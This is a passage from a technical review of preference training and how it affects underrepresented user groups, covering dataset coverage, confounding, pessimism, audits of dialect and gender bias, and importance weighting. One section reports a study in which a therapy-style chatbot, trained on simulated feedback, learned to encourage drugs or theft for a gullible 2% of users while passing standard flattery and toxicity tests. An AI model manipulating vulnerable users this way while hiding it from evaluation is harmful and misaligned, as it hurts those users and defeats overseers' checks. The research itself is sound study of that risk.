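To test whether missing answers affect training, Zhang and colleagues took opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers. One came from repeated runs of a single Llama model, one was PRISM's original mix of answers from 21 models, and one came from asking the same Llama model for several diverse answers at once. GPT-4o then labelled each set as if every user preferred the same value. This meant no minority could be outvoted, so any failure to learn the value had to come from the answers or the training method.

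They tried four methods on each set. Prompting showed the model ten examples of preferred answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the preferred answers. DPO started from the supervised model, as did group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several newly generated answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the tuned 8-billion-parameter model closer to the target value than the original model. A result of 50 per cent means no change.

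| Method | Traditional, one model | Traditional, 21 models | Traditional, diverse | Survival, one model | Survival, 21 models | Survival, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 49% | 51% | 53% | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Group relative policy optimisation | 51% | 58% | 83% | 49% | 65% | 80% |

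With diverse candidates, the three methods that change the model's weights learned both values well. A 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with win rates between 71 and 88 per cent. Diverse candidates from one model also worked much better than ordinary candidates from 21 models, so asking for variety is more effective than adding models to the logging policy.

Training on the 21 models' answers did produce small gains, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from ordinary candidates. Diverse candidates did not always help, since prompting the smaller model towards survival values worked worse with them than with PRISM's original answers.

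The reinforcement-learning row is the most surprising, because that method gets a judgement on every new answer the model writes. But it can only reinforce answers the model writes, and after fine-tuning on ordinary candidates, the model presumably wrote few traditional ones. Online training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the answers missing from the data.

GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results. It agreed with hand labels 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the same model for both tasks keeps the comparison fair, because they are testing whether training can recover GPT-4o's preferences from each dataset. This is a good defence of the negative result, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would prefer the tuned models.

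The researchers also acknowledge that two dimensions are enough to show a failure but too few to show that diverse sampling works for preferences in general. For example, asking for answers that reflect diverse values might not produce a plain-language answer about a medicine, because reading level isn't a value. A developer may have to know what kind of variety a group needs before asking for it.

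### Putting the missing answers into a dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

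Better coverage of answers did not solve the shortage of annotators from some groups. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English because the instructions were in English. The team built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity but had to give up on balancing education. In the American sample, only 8 per cent had no education beyond secondary school.

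In the first outside test, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (*PLURAL*, 2026) used DPO to train a Llama model on Community Alignment. They then compared the model's answers on 900 dilemmas with national scores from GLOBE, a study of middle managers' values. The training brought the model moderately closer to India's scores but not to Brazil's.

They built their own dataset so that the wanted answer is always in the log. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large values survey and had language models turn each person's answers into scenarios, each with one reply that fits the person's stated values and one that conflicts with them. DPO on these pairs reduced the distance from national scores by 16 per cent (Japan) to 28 per cent (India). In blind comparisons with the model trained on Community Alignment, evaluators in India judged this model's answers more typical of their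 country's values 62 per cent of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. The evaluators judged what was typical of their country, which may differ from what they would want themselves.

A model can learn what a group wants only if the data includes the answers that group prefers, but much of the difference between countries can still disappear in training. The models tuned with DPO preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the real national profiles, compared with 30 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

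### When people's questions and preferences go together

A log can also contain every kind of question, every kind of answer and every group, but lack some of the combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why this is likely when users write their own prompts. A person's aims influence both what they ask and how they judge the reply. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A model trained on their clicks may learn to favor jargon for all niche medical questions, even though the preference came from the experts and a worried patient with the same question would not share it.

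In causal inference, a confounder is a factor that influences both the treatment people receive and the outcome. Here the treatment is the prompt with its two answers, the outcome is the user's choice between them, and the confounder is the user's aims. Knowing each user's aims would remove the confounding, but only if the log also has overlap, which means that people with each aim have some chance of judging every kind of exchange. Without overlap, the log contains no evidence of how the patient would judge answers to the expert's question.

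Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which the two sets of labellers mostly judged different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness judgements on prompts designed to elicit harm. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a labeller's aim matched the type of prompt. Each training set had 30,000 examples, divided equally between the two aims, and the reward models were always given the aim that applied.

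The table gives their accuracy on unseen examples where the aim and the prompt type did not match. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training examples where aim and prompt matched | Basic model | Separate output for each aim | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

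The adversarial version discourages the model from storing clues about which aim a prompt suggests. It helped only when the log had some mismatched examples. The three models trained without mismatches scored between 64 and 68 per cent on matched examples, so a test set drawn from the same log would not have revealed the failure.

Both aims had equal shares of the data, so balancing the groups could not have fixed this. The experiment does not closely match real use, because the mismatched labels were synthetic, the researchers trained small networks on top of a frozen Llama model, and real users rarely state their aims.

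Features of the answers can be correlated in the same way. In a second experiment, the correct label depended on both truthfulness and how well an answer followed instructions. In the hard cases, one answer was better on one feature and worse on the other. The reward model got 64.5 per cent of these right when the two features were uncorrelated in training, and 59.7 per cent when their correlation was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. Similarly, if all the plain answers in a log are also short, it is impossible to tell from N's choices whether its members want simple wording or short answers.

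Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and answers to people at random, or deliberately varying one feature at a time. Community Alignment's shared prompts are a step in this direction. But people then judge replies to questions they didn't ask, and as Zhang and colleagues point out about their own survey, they may apply different standards to replies they need.

### Pessimism about poorly covered answers

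Offline reinforcement learning has a standard response to poor coverage, called pessimism. Instead of choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward, the learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and maximises

$$\hat r(x,y) - \Gamma(x,y)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward estimated from the log, and Γ is large when the log has little data on similar answers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version for tasks with several steps, which also counts the estimated value of later steps. The penalty is needed because a learner comparing many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and offline it can't try the answer and discover the mistake. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this penalty with the optimism common in online learning, where the learner tries uncertain options to find out about them.

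This caution can harm a small group. Suppose the technical answer has an estimated reward of 0.5 from 10,000 comparisons, and the plain answer has 0.9 from 20. If the penalty is 2 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, the technical answer scores 0.48 and the plain one 0.45. The pessimistic learner picks the technical answer, although it estimates a much higher reward for the plain one.

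The result depends on whose data the developer uses to estimate rewards. If the developer estimates rewards separately for N, and N's members have rarely judged technical answers, pessimism would make the model less likely to give them technical answers. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method of this general kind, in which both the reward and the penalty depend on the user's characteristics. If a group has little data of any kind, every answer to its members would still receive a large penalty.

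Researchers have applied only some forms of pessimism to language models. Song and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that needs the data to cover only the best policy, but say that it is computationally intractable and hard to scale to large models. They suspect that the usual constraint, which keeps the model close to a reference model, is too weak a substitute, because the model can stay close on average while making a few rare answers vastly more likely. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic and reports good results without that constraint. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a pessimistic penalty when choosing among several finished answers.

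The guarantees for both methods depend on the log covering good answers. We can infer from the formula that pessimism would work against a small group, but these experiments don't demonstrate it. By the same reasoning, a little more data might be enough to help. In the example, three more comparisons would change the choice to the plain answer if its estimated reward stayed at 0.9, but the logging policy would first have to write some plain answers for people to compare.

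## Are underrepresented users served worse after training?

Whether training leaves a small group worse off is hard to establish, partly because "worse" has two meanings. A group may be worse off than other users, or worse off than before training, and neither implies the other. Let $u_g$ be how well the trained model serves group $g$, and $u_g^0$ how well the model served it before training. Training widens the gap between M and N by

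$$(u_M - u_N) - (u_M^0 - u_N^0)$$

If M gains 30 points and N gains 15, the gap grows by 15 points although both groups are better off. A wider gap also doesn't show that N's small share of the log caused it. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the training with more of N's labels and change nothing else. Few studies come close to doing this, and many involve no real users.

### Majority and minority opinions under DPO

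In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration using preferences inferred from survey answers. They took survey questions about global issues answered by people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and used GPT-3.5 to turn each answer option into a chat reply. They then built preference pairs, choosing the winning opinions according to each country's survey results. "Minority" here means the rarest opinion on a question, not a demographic group.

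One study used DPO to tune two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, and tracked the reward margin, which is the model's implied reward for the winning reply minus that for the losing one. The margin rose for majority preferences, but for minority preferences it stayed negative and fell further.

Much of this follows from arithmetic, because when two people disagree about the same pair, one person's margin can rise only if the other's falls. In the two-group example, DPO fits a difference of 0.654 in favour of A, so the margin is +0.654 for someone who picked A and −0.654 for someone who picked B. The experiment confirms that real training behaves as the formula predicts, but it doesn't measure how often real groups disagree in this way.

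Yao and colleagues also measured the distance between the opinions each model expressed and the survey results, where zero means the two distributions match. For Pythia and American opinions, the distance rose from 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.352 after DPO. It also more than doubled for the other two countries. DPO therefore undid much of what the model had learned about the range of opinion.

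Their remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, has the model state an opinion and then write a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the model to state each opinion as often as it appears in the survey. Another applies DPO to the replies for a given opinion, so that the preferences of people with different opinions no longer conflict during training. This reduced the distance to 0.068 for the United States, 0.083 for Pakistan and 0.087 for South Africa. Margins rose for both minority and majority preferences. The method also came closest to the real spread of ratings when the researchers trained models on Amazon users' film reviews.

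A model that reproduces a country's opinions is useful for simulating a survey, but it may not serve people who hold rarer opinions. If 8 per cent of people hold a view, the model will express it about 8 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking. On the medicine question, a reader in N would get the plain-language answer only by chance. The method also needs a separate model for each country and training data with the opinion behind each reply labelled.

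### Labels from real annotators

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on real people's choices from PRISM and from the English part of Community Alignment. They then measured the margin, which is how much more probable the chosen answer was than the rejected one under the model. Education groups with few comparisons in the data tended to have below-average margins. The overall average does not show this because those groups have little weight in it.

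This is roughly what we would expect if having a small share of the logs harms a group, but the evidence is weak. The researchers sampled only 425 test examples from each dataset, so the smallest groups' averages are based on very few choices. They also don't report each group's margin before DPO, so the gaps may predate training. Their proposed method, which lets the strength of preferences vary between examples, raised the average margin across groups on PRISM. But a method can raise margins by pushing probabilities further apart without ranking more pairs correctly.

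Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine existing reward models with the ratings of PRISM participants. For every pair of replies that a participant had scored, they checked whether the reward model preferred the same reply as the participant. A group's agreement rate is the percentage of its pairs for which it did. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, and how many reward models had agreement rates that differed significantly between groups at the 5 per cent level.

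| Characteristic | Largest gap between groups, in percentage points (range across models) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
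| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |

The differences by ethnicity and location are the most convincing, because they appear in nearly all the models and often have tiny p-values. The gaps for religion are larger but less reliable. Religion has many categories, some of them very small, and when many averages are noisy, the highest and lowest will be far apart even if the groups don't differ. The p-values are probably all too low, because the test appears to treat the six pairs formed from four replies to a prompt as independent, although one person scored them all.

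Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because data labelling is unevenly spread geographically. This is plausible, but they had no demographic data on the people who labelled the reward models' training sets. A group could also have low agreement because its members asked questions that drew replies of nearly equal quality, or because they used the rating slider less consistently.

They then fine-tuned two reward models to give more equal scores to answers that GPT-4o had written from different groups' points of view. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Both models also became worse at judging answers in general, and the larger one's score on ordinary chat fell from 91.6 to 81.8. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups that had been poorly matched. A smaller gap alone would not prove this, because a reward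 model that gave every answer the same score would have no gap and would be useless to everyone. Methods that train for the worst-served group avoid this problem by targeting that group's own result.

A language model tuned with a biased reward model does not always become biased itself. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested the Starling reward model on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. On average, it scored 99.4 per cent of other countries below the United States. But the rankings of the language model tuned with it correlated little with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues think the language model kept its base model's rankings because such questions rarely came up in tuning.

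### A village of simulated people

Because groups in a real log differ in many ways at once, some researchers simulate the people instead. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created the "10th Village", 5,000 synthetic people with personality profiles and with ages, genders, education and incomes that follow American census figures. Each villager expressed a preference between replies to ten everyday problems about money, work or relationships. The researchers trained a Llama model on all 50,000 pairs with DPO, and a judging model scored how well its replies matched each villager's preferences before and after training.

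More educated villagers gained very slightly more from training. A one-unit increase in education raised the improvement by 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of problem mattered far more. Replies about relationships improved by 0.075 less than replies about money or work. Age and income had no significant effect.

Berber and Oğuztüzün warn that training may systematically disadvantage less educated people, but their experiment can't support that conclusion. The same Llama model generated the data, learned from it and judged the results. If the simulated villagers with degrees prefer answers that are easy for Llama to write, that may reflect a stereotype of graduates in the model. The researchers shuffled the education labels 1,000 times and never got as large an effect for relationship problems, which rules out chance but not a stereotype. The pattern also survived when they hid or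 scrambled the profiles shown to the judge, but the villagers' choices were still simulated.

Synthetic preferences are a particularly poor substitute for those of underrepresented users. A language model can imitate people only as well as its training text allows, and people who seldom write online are scarce in that text too. The work on demographic prompting showed that telling a model an annotator's gender barely improves its predictions of their labels. A simulation may therefore show differences between groups that don't exist or miss real ones. It is better suited to testing whether an algorithm behaves as intended when the experimenter knows the preferences exactly. The villagers' shares of the log also matched the census, so the experiment didn't test underrepresentation.

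### When training singles out a small group

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, but to study how training could affect a vulnerable minority. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds, and a Llama model simulated their feedback. Two per cent of the users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. These users rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded sound advice.

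The researchers trained another copy of the Llama model on this feedback, using a method related to DPO that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeated the process for several rounds, with new conversations each time. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible 2 per cent and kept giving appropriate advice to everyone else. The result held even when the backgrounds did not say the user was gullible.

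In the two-group example, N supplied a tenth of the labels and had almost no influence because everyone sent the same prompt, so the model couldn't tell who was asking. Here, the conversation contains clues about the user. If only members of N write prompts with a certain clue, then all the labels for those prompts come from N, and $P$ is N's own rate of choosing A. N's share of the whole log then doesn't matter, provided there is enough data for the model to learn the pattern.

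The majority's preferences therefore need not override those of a recognisable minority. This would help readers in N if their messages showed that they needed plain language and they rewarded plain answers. It hurt the simulated users because their feedback rewarded something bad for them. A shortage of people or answers didn't cause this harm, and giving their feedback more weight would have made it worse.

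This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If training raises satisfaction by 1 point for 98 per cent of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2 per cent, the average still rises by 0.58 points. A test of 1,000 random conversations would include only about 20 with the affected users. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, presumably because the test prompts lacked the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

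Breaking down the thumbs-up rate by type of user would not have revealed the harm either, because the susceptible users liked the replies. Someone would have had to read their conversations to find it. The usual precautions were also unreliable. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

No real person took part, and the researchers chose feedback that would reward manipulation. They call such feedback plausible for "certain minorities" of users, which seems fair, but the experiment shows only what training can do with it, not how often this happens. The experiment also collected new replies in every round. A model trained on a single fixed log could learn to manipulate users only if the log already contained examples of manipulation or something similar.

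### Released models before and after tuning

Audits of released models avoid simulated preferences. Some developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, so auditors can see when a gap appears. Ryan and colleagues compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families in this way. To test dialects, they gave the models transcripts of real American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers playing a game in which one person gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models had to guess the word.

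Before tuning, the models correctly guessed about 5 to 8 per cent of the words in every dialect. Supervised fine-tuning of the Mistral model then raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Across the models, accuracy rose for all the groups, but the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

Preference tuning had much less effect. It significantly improved one model's accuracy for American speakers, and another model's changes were not significant. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for three of the four finished chat models, so the makeup of the human annotator pool could not explain their results.

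The audit can't rule out a gap from pretraining, because a model that gets only 5 per cent of answers right in every dialect scores too low to reveal much of one. The base models may already have understood American speakers better but followed the game's instructions too poorly for the difference to show in their scores.

Performance across languages depended on the supervised data. About 13 per cent of Tülu's supervised examples were in languages other than English, and its question answering improved in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr's data were 99.9 per cent English, and its performance fell significantly in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data. Here too, much of the decline seems to have come from a shortage of relevant data before preference tuning.

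Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of real respondents in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans. The chat version agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 percentage points. Meta hasn't released the intermediate version, so people outside the company can't tell which stage caused the change.

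Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) separated the training stages more cleanly in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*. They had 16 models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and used a classifier to count negative portrayals. Some of the models had gone straight from pretraining to DPO, and others had supervised fine-tuning first. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models wrote negatively about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than about men and women in general.

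| Model | Base | DPO only | Supervised only | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that DPO usually reduces the gap when applied directly to the base model. Their figures support this for the two Pythia models, but the gap hardly changed for the smaller Llama and more than doubled for the larger one. When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, it widened the gap further for Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. The effect of the same kind of preference data can therefore depend on the reference model.

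This study measures how models write about a group, not how well they serve its members, and it involved no users. A model might give a nonbinary person excellent help with a tax return and still write gloomy stories about nonbinary characters.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent stage-by-stage audit, tests whether chatbots reply in the user's variety of English. The researchers wrote 287 requests and used rules to convert them into varieties such as British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They tested ten openly documented model families. Before tuning, the models matched British spelling to some extent but hardly ever matched African American English grammar. After tuning, they replied mostly in standard American English, whatever variety the request was in.

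DPO can reward some language varieties more than others even when the model's replies are similar. Kou and colleagues took two versions of a reply with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how DPO had changed their relative probability. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply was before training, DPO favoured matching British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was small, about 2 per cent in probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Without the adjustment, the result reversed for one model.

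The cause could be prestige, or just that changing "color" to "colour" is easier than changing grammar. The base model the researchers examined most closely already favoured the more prestigious varieties, so tuning did not create that ranking. A reply in standard English is also not necessarily worse service. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether they want a chatbot to talk like them.

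### Pretraining, harder tasks or too few labels?

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same problems in two dialects and found that they reason less well in African American English. Because the problems were the same, the gap cannot be explained by one group asking harder questions. The problems covered mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, and the gap appeared in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

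Part of the cause lies in pretraining. Yang calculated how learning from each text would change the weights of nine base models. The changes from the two versions of the same problem differed more in direction than the changes from two unrelated texts in standard English. These models had not yet had any preference training, so preference logs can't explain the difference. Splitting text into single characters instead of word pieces didn't close the accuracy gap, so the way models divide up words is not the whole cause.

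Reward models may add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 test items into African American English and ran 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average for the translated items, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. All 17 also scored the translated answers lower than the originals.

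The translation may explain some of this. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American one and two showed no clear preference. Those texts came without prompts, which may have affected the scores, but the mixed result suggests that some of the original penalty was for awkward machine-translated sentences. The accuracy test also assumes that speakers of the dialect would choose the same answers as the original labellers.

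Giving groups equal amounts of training data doesn't guarantee equal results. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for 13 American groups so that one group's data couldn't outweigh another's. They inferred each group's preferences from real respondents' answers to Pew surveys, and a language model wrote the replies. The groups they compared had the same questions and the same number of preference pairs, 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans. They then checked how often each model favoured its group's most common answer to new questions.

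DPO improved the match for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened in every comparison. The increase was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. The base model matched Democrats better than Republicans, and Democrats also gained more from training, which roughly doubled the gap. It matched men better than women, but women gained about three times as much and ended up better matched. Differences in the base model therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and data shares can't explain any of it because each group had equal data. Ali and colleagues had also found that models differed when trained on equal data from each group.

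Preference training can also help small groups. In *CroCo* (2026), models trained with DPO on multilingual pairs made from models' own answers beat the base models in all seven languages of the main test. One of the models also improved in four low-resource languages, but it narrowed its deficit against a larger model in only two of them, Galician and Maltese. The comparisons with the base model show that speakers of these languages are likely to get better answers than before, but they don't show that the answers are as good as those English speakers get.

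None of these results isolates the effect of a group's small share of the log. Kou and colleagues came closest, by changing how much dialect a log contained. Fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts in two public preference datasets showed signs of dialect. The researchers repeated the DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model with added pairs in which a reply in African American English or Singlish beat the same reply in standard English. They scored how far replies adapted to the user, where 0 meant not at all and 1 meant the replies differed as much as the requests did.

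Adding pairs until they made up 14 per cent of the log had no detectable effect on dialect features absent from those pairs. At 33 per cent, the score rose in all four training runs, by 0.02 to 0.09. But the model also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English, and in some runs it heavily exaggerated Singlish.

The researchers then kept the share at a third and changed the content of the pairs. Some rewarded matching the user, some penalised exaggeration, and some rewarded standard English for people who wrote in it. These balanced pairs raised the score by 0.17, with no detectable increase in dialect for standard English users. An improved version of the one-sided pairs raised it by a similar amount, 0.20, but still imposed dialect on standard English users and exaggerated Singlish. The balanced pairs still produced some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard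 English, and they had little effect on a larger model. The experiment changed the amount of dialect in the log, not the number of people who speak it. But at the same share of the log, the content of the pairs determined whether improving responses for one group made them worse for another.

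## Can importance weighting correct the imbalance?

Survey researchers often reach too few people from some group, and they usually correct for this by giving more weight to the answers of those they did reach. Developers can do the same with preference pairs from underrepresented users. An importance weight multiplies a pair's term in the DPO loss, so a pair with a weight of 5 contributes as much to the loss as five copies of that pair.

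### A weight for each group

To make the log resemble the intended users, each group's weight has to be the ratio of its two shares:

$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

In the two-group example, M's labels get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and N's get 0.5/0.1, or 5. Multiplying a group's share of the log by its weight gives its share of the users, so A's weighted share of the labels is

$$\sum_g p_g\, w_g\, \sigma(\Delta_g) = \sum_g q_g\, \sigma(\Delta_g)$$

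This comes to 36.6 per cent instead of 65.8, so the trained model writes A 0.4 per cent of the time instead of 99.9. The result would be the same if half the labels had come from N.

The price is precision, because a few labels now carry much of the total weight. The effective sample size expresses the loss as a number of equally weighted labels:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

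The table shows how it falls as fewer of the 10,000 labels in a log come from N, while N remains half of the users.

| N's share of the log | Labels from N | Weight on each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 1.7 | 8,400 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 40 |

A developer could also balance the log by throwing away M's labels until both groups had the same number. With N at 10 per cent, that would leave 2,000 labels, so weighting wastes fewer.

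These figures assume that labels are equally noisy in both groups. In the example, N's members almost all pick B, so their labels have little noise and 1,000 are more than enough. The figures also assume that labels are independent. If 20 people supplied N's 1,000 labels, the log reflects only those 20 people's tastes, and a weight of 5 amplifies their quirks along with the preferences they share with the rest of N.

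### What the weights leave unchanged

Group weights correct only each group's share of the data. If N really makes up 10 per cent of users, both weights are 1, and DPO still favours A although B has the slightly higher average reward. A developer could make B win by giving N's labels more than about 4.2 times the weight of M's, but nothing in the labels would justify that number, and choosing it would be a judgement about whose needs should count for more.

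Weights can't supply missing answers either. If N's members compared a plain answer with a technical one only 20 times, a weight of 5 makes those comparisons count as 100 but adds no information.

Self-selection is harder to notice, because the weighted shares will look right. Weighting by $q_g/p_g$ relies on the members of N in the log judging answers like the members outside it. Suppose that a screening test like OpenAI's admitted mainly those members of N who are comfortable with technical language, and that they pick A half the time. Giving N half of the total weight then lowers A's share of the labels from 71 to 62 per cent, so A still wins, and the developer still hasn't learned what most members of N want.

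### Weights for people and weights for answers

The group ratio is one part of a larger correction. To make a record fully representative of actual use, a developer would multiply three ratios:

$$\frac{q_g}{p_g}\;\times\;\frac{P_{\mathrm{use}}(x\mid g)}{P_{\mathrm{log}}(x\mid g)}\;\times\;\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)}$$

The first ratio corrects for who gave the label, and the second for what that group asks. The third corrects for which answers people saw, with μ as the logging policy and π as the model in training. Researchers also use the third ratio to estimate a new model's performance from old feedback. A fourth ratio, for the label itself, cancels out only if there is no self-selection within groups.

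Most work on weighting in preference learning concerns the third ratio. In *WPO* (Weighted Preference Optimization), Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO treats a pair the model might generate the same as a pair it would never generate. They imagine drawing new pairs from the current model and keeping only those already labelled in the log. Each logged pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities under that model, so they use that product as its weight.

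Raw probabilities of long texts are tiny and vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the average probability per token, rescaled so that the model's own typical answers get a weight near 1. On about 63,000 pairs written by other models, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 20.6 per cent with DPO to 24.4 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate rose from 28.2 to 33.8 per cent.

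The derivation assumes that no pair of answers appears in the log with both labels, which rules out the two-group example. If we apply the weights to that example anyway, A still has 65.8 per cent of the labels, because every record contains the same two answers and therefore gets the same weight.

In a varied log, these weights could even disadvantage a small group. If the model rarely writes plain answers, pairs containing one will tend to get low weights, and those are the pairs in which readers in N can express their main preference. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhou and colleagues did not compare groups of users.

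Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the WPO weight leaves out the logging policy's probabilities, so it is not a true importance weight. It would be correct only if the logging policy had generated every possible answer equally often.

They use the full ratio to retrain a reward model rather than in DPO. A reward model learns from answers written before reinforcement learning begins, and its scores become unreliable as the language model's answers change. So they pause reinforcement learning, give more weight to old pairs that resemble the model's current answers, refit the reward model on the same labels, and continue. With a 1-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task, their method had a win rate of 73.6 per cent against reference summaries, compared with 62.9 for ordinary reinforcement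 learning, 47.0 for WPO and 43.7 for DPO.

The weights probably account for only part of this gain. To control their variance, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty to keep the model close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6 per cent, the new penalty alone 67.5, and the full method 71.7.

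The main experiments used another reward model in place of human judges, so there were no groups of people to be over- or underrepresented. The method's derivation cancels the probability of the label by assuming that people judge a given pair the same way whichever model wrote it. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed set of people, but it means the method leaves the mix of people in the log unchanged.

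Answer weights don't always correct the mismatch between logged answers and the model's own, either. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech generator to prefer real recordings to its own output, which was very different. The original model got 3.9 per cent of words wrong. DPO raised this to 4.6 per cent at β = 0.1 and 29.8 per cent at β = 0.01. WPO, which weights pairs by probability, raised it to 4.8 and 25.6 per cent. These are single results from one setting, but they show that weighting didn't protect the model from poorly matched data.

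### Copying labels to match a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) weighted annotators by group in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR computes the ratio $q_g/p_g$ for each group, rescales the ratios to whole numbers, and copies each label from a group that many times. The researchers tested it on classifiers for offensive tweets, not on preference pairs.

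The experiment started with 3,000 tweets, each labelled by many people, and simulated a population with equal numbers of strict and lenient annotators. The strict annotators were between 5 and 30 percentage points more likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the lenient ones were less likely by the same amount. A representative dataset had six strict and six lenient labels per tweet. One unbalanced dataset had six lenient and three strict labels per tweet, and another had nine lenient and three strict. PAIR took the six-and-three dataset and copied each strict label once, giving six of each.

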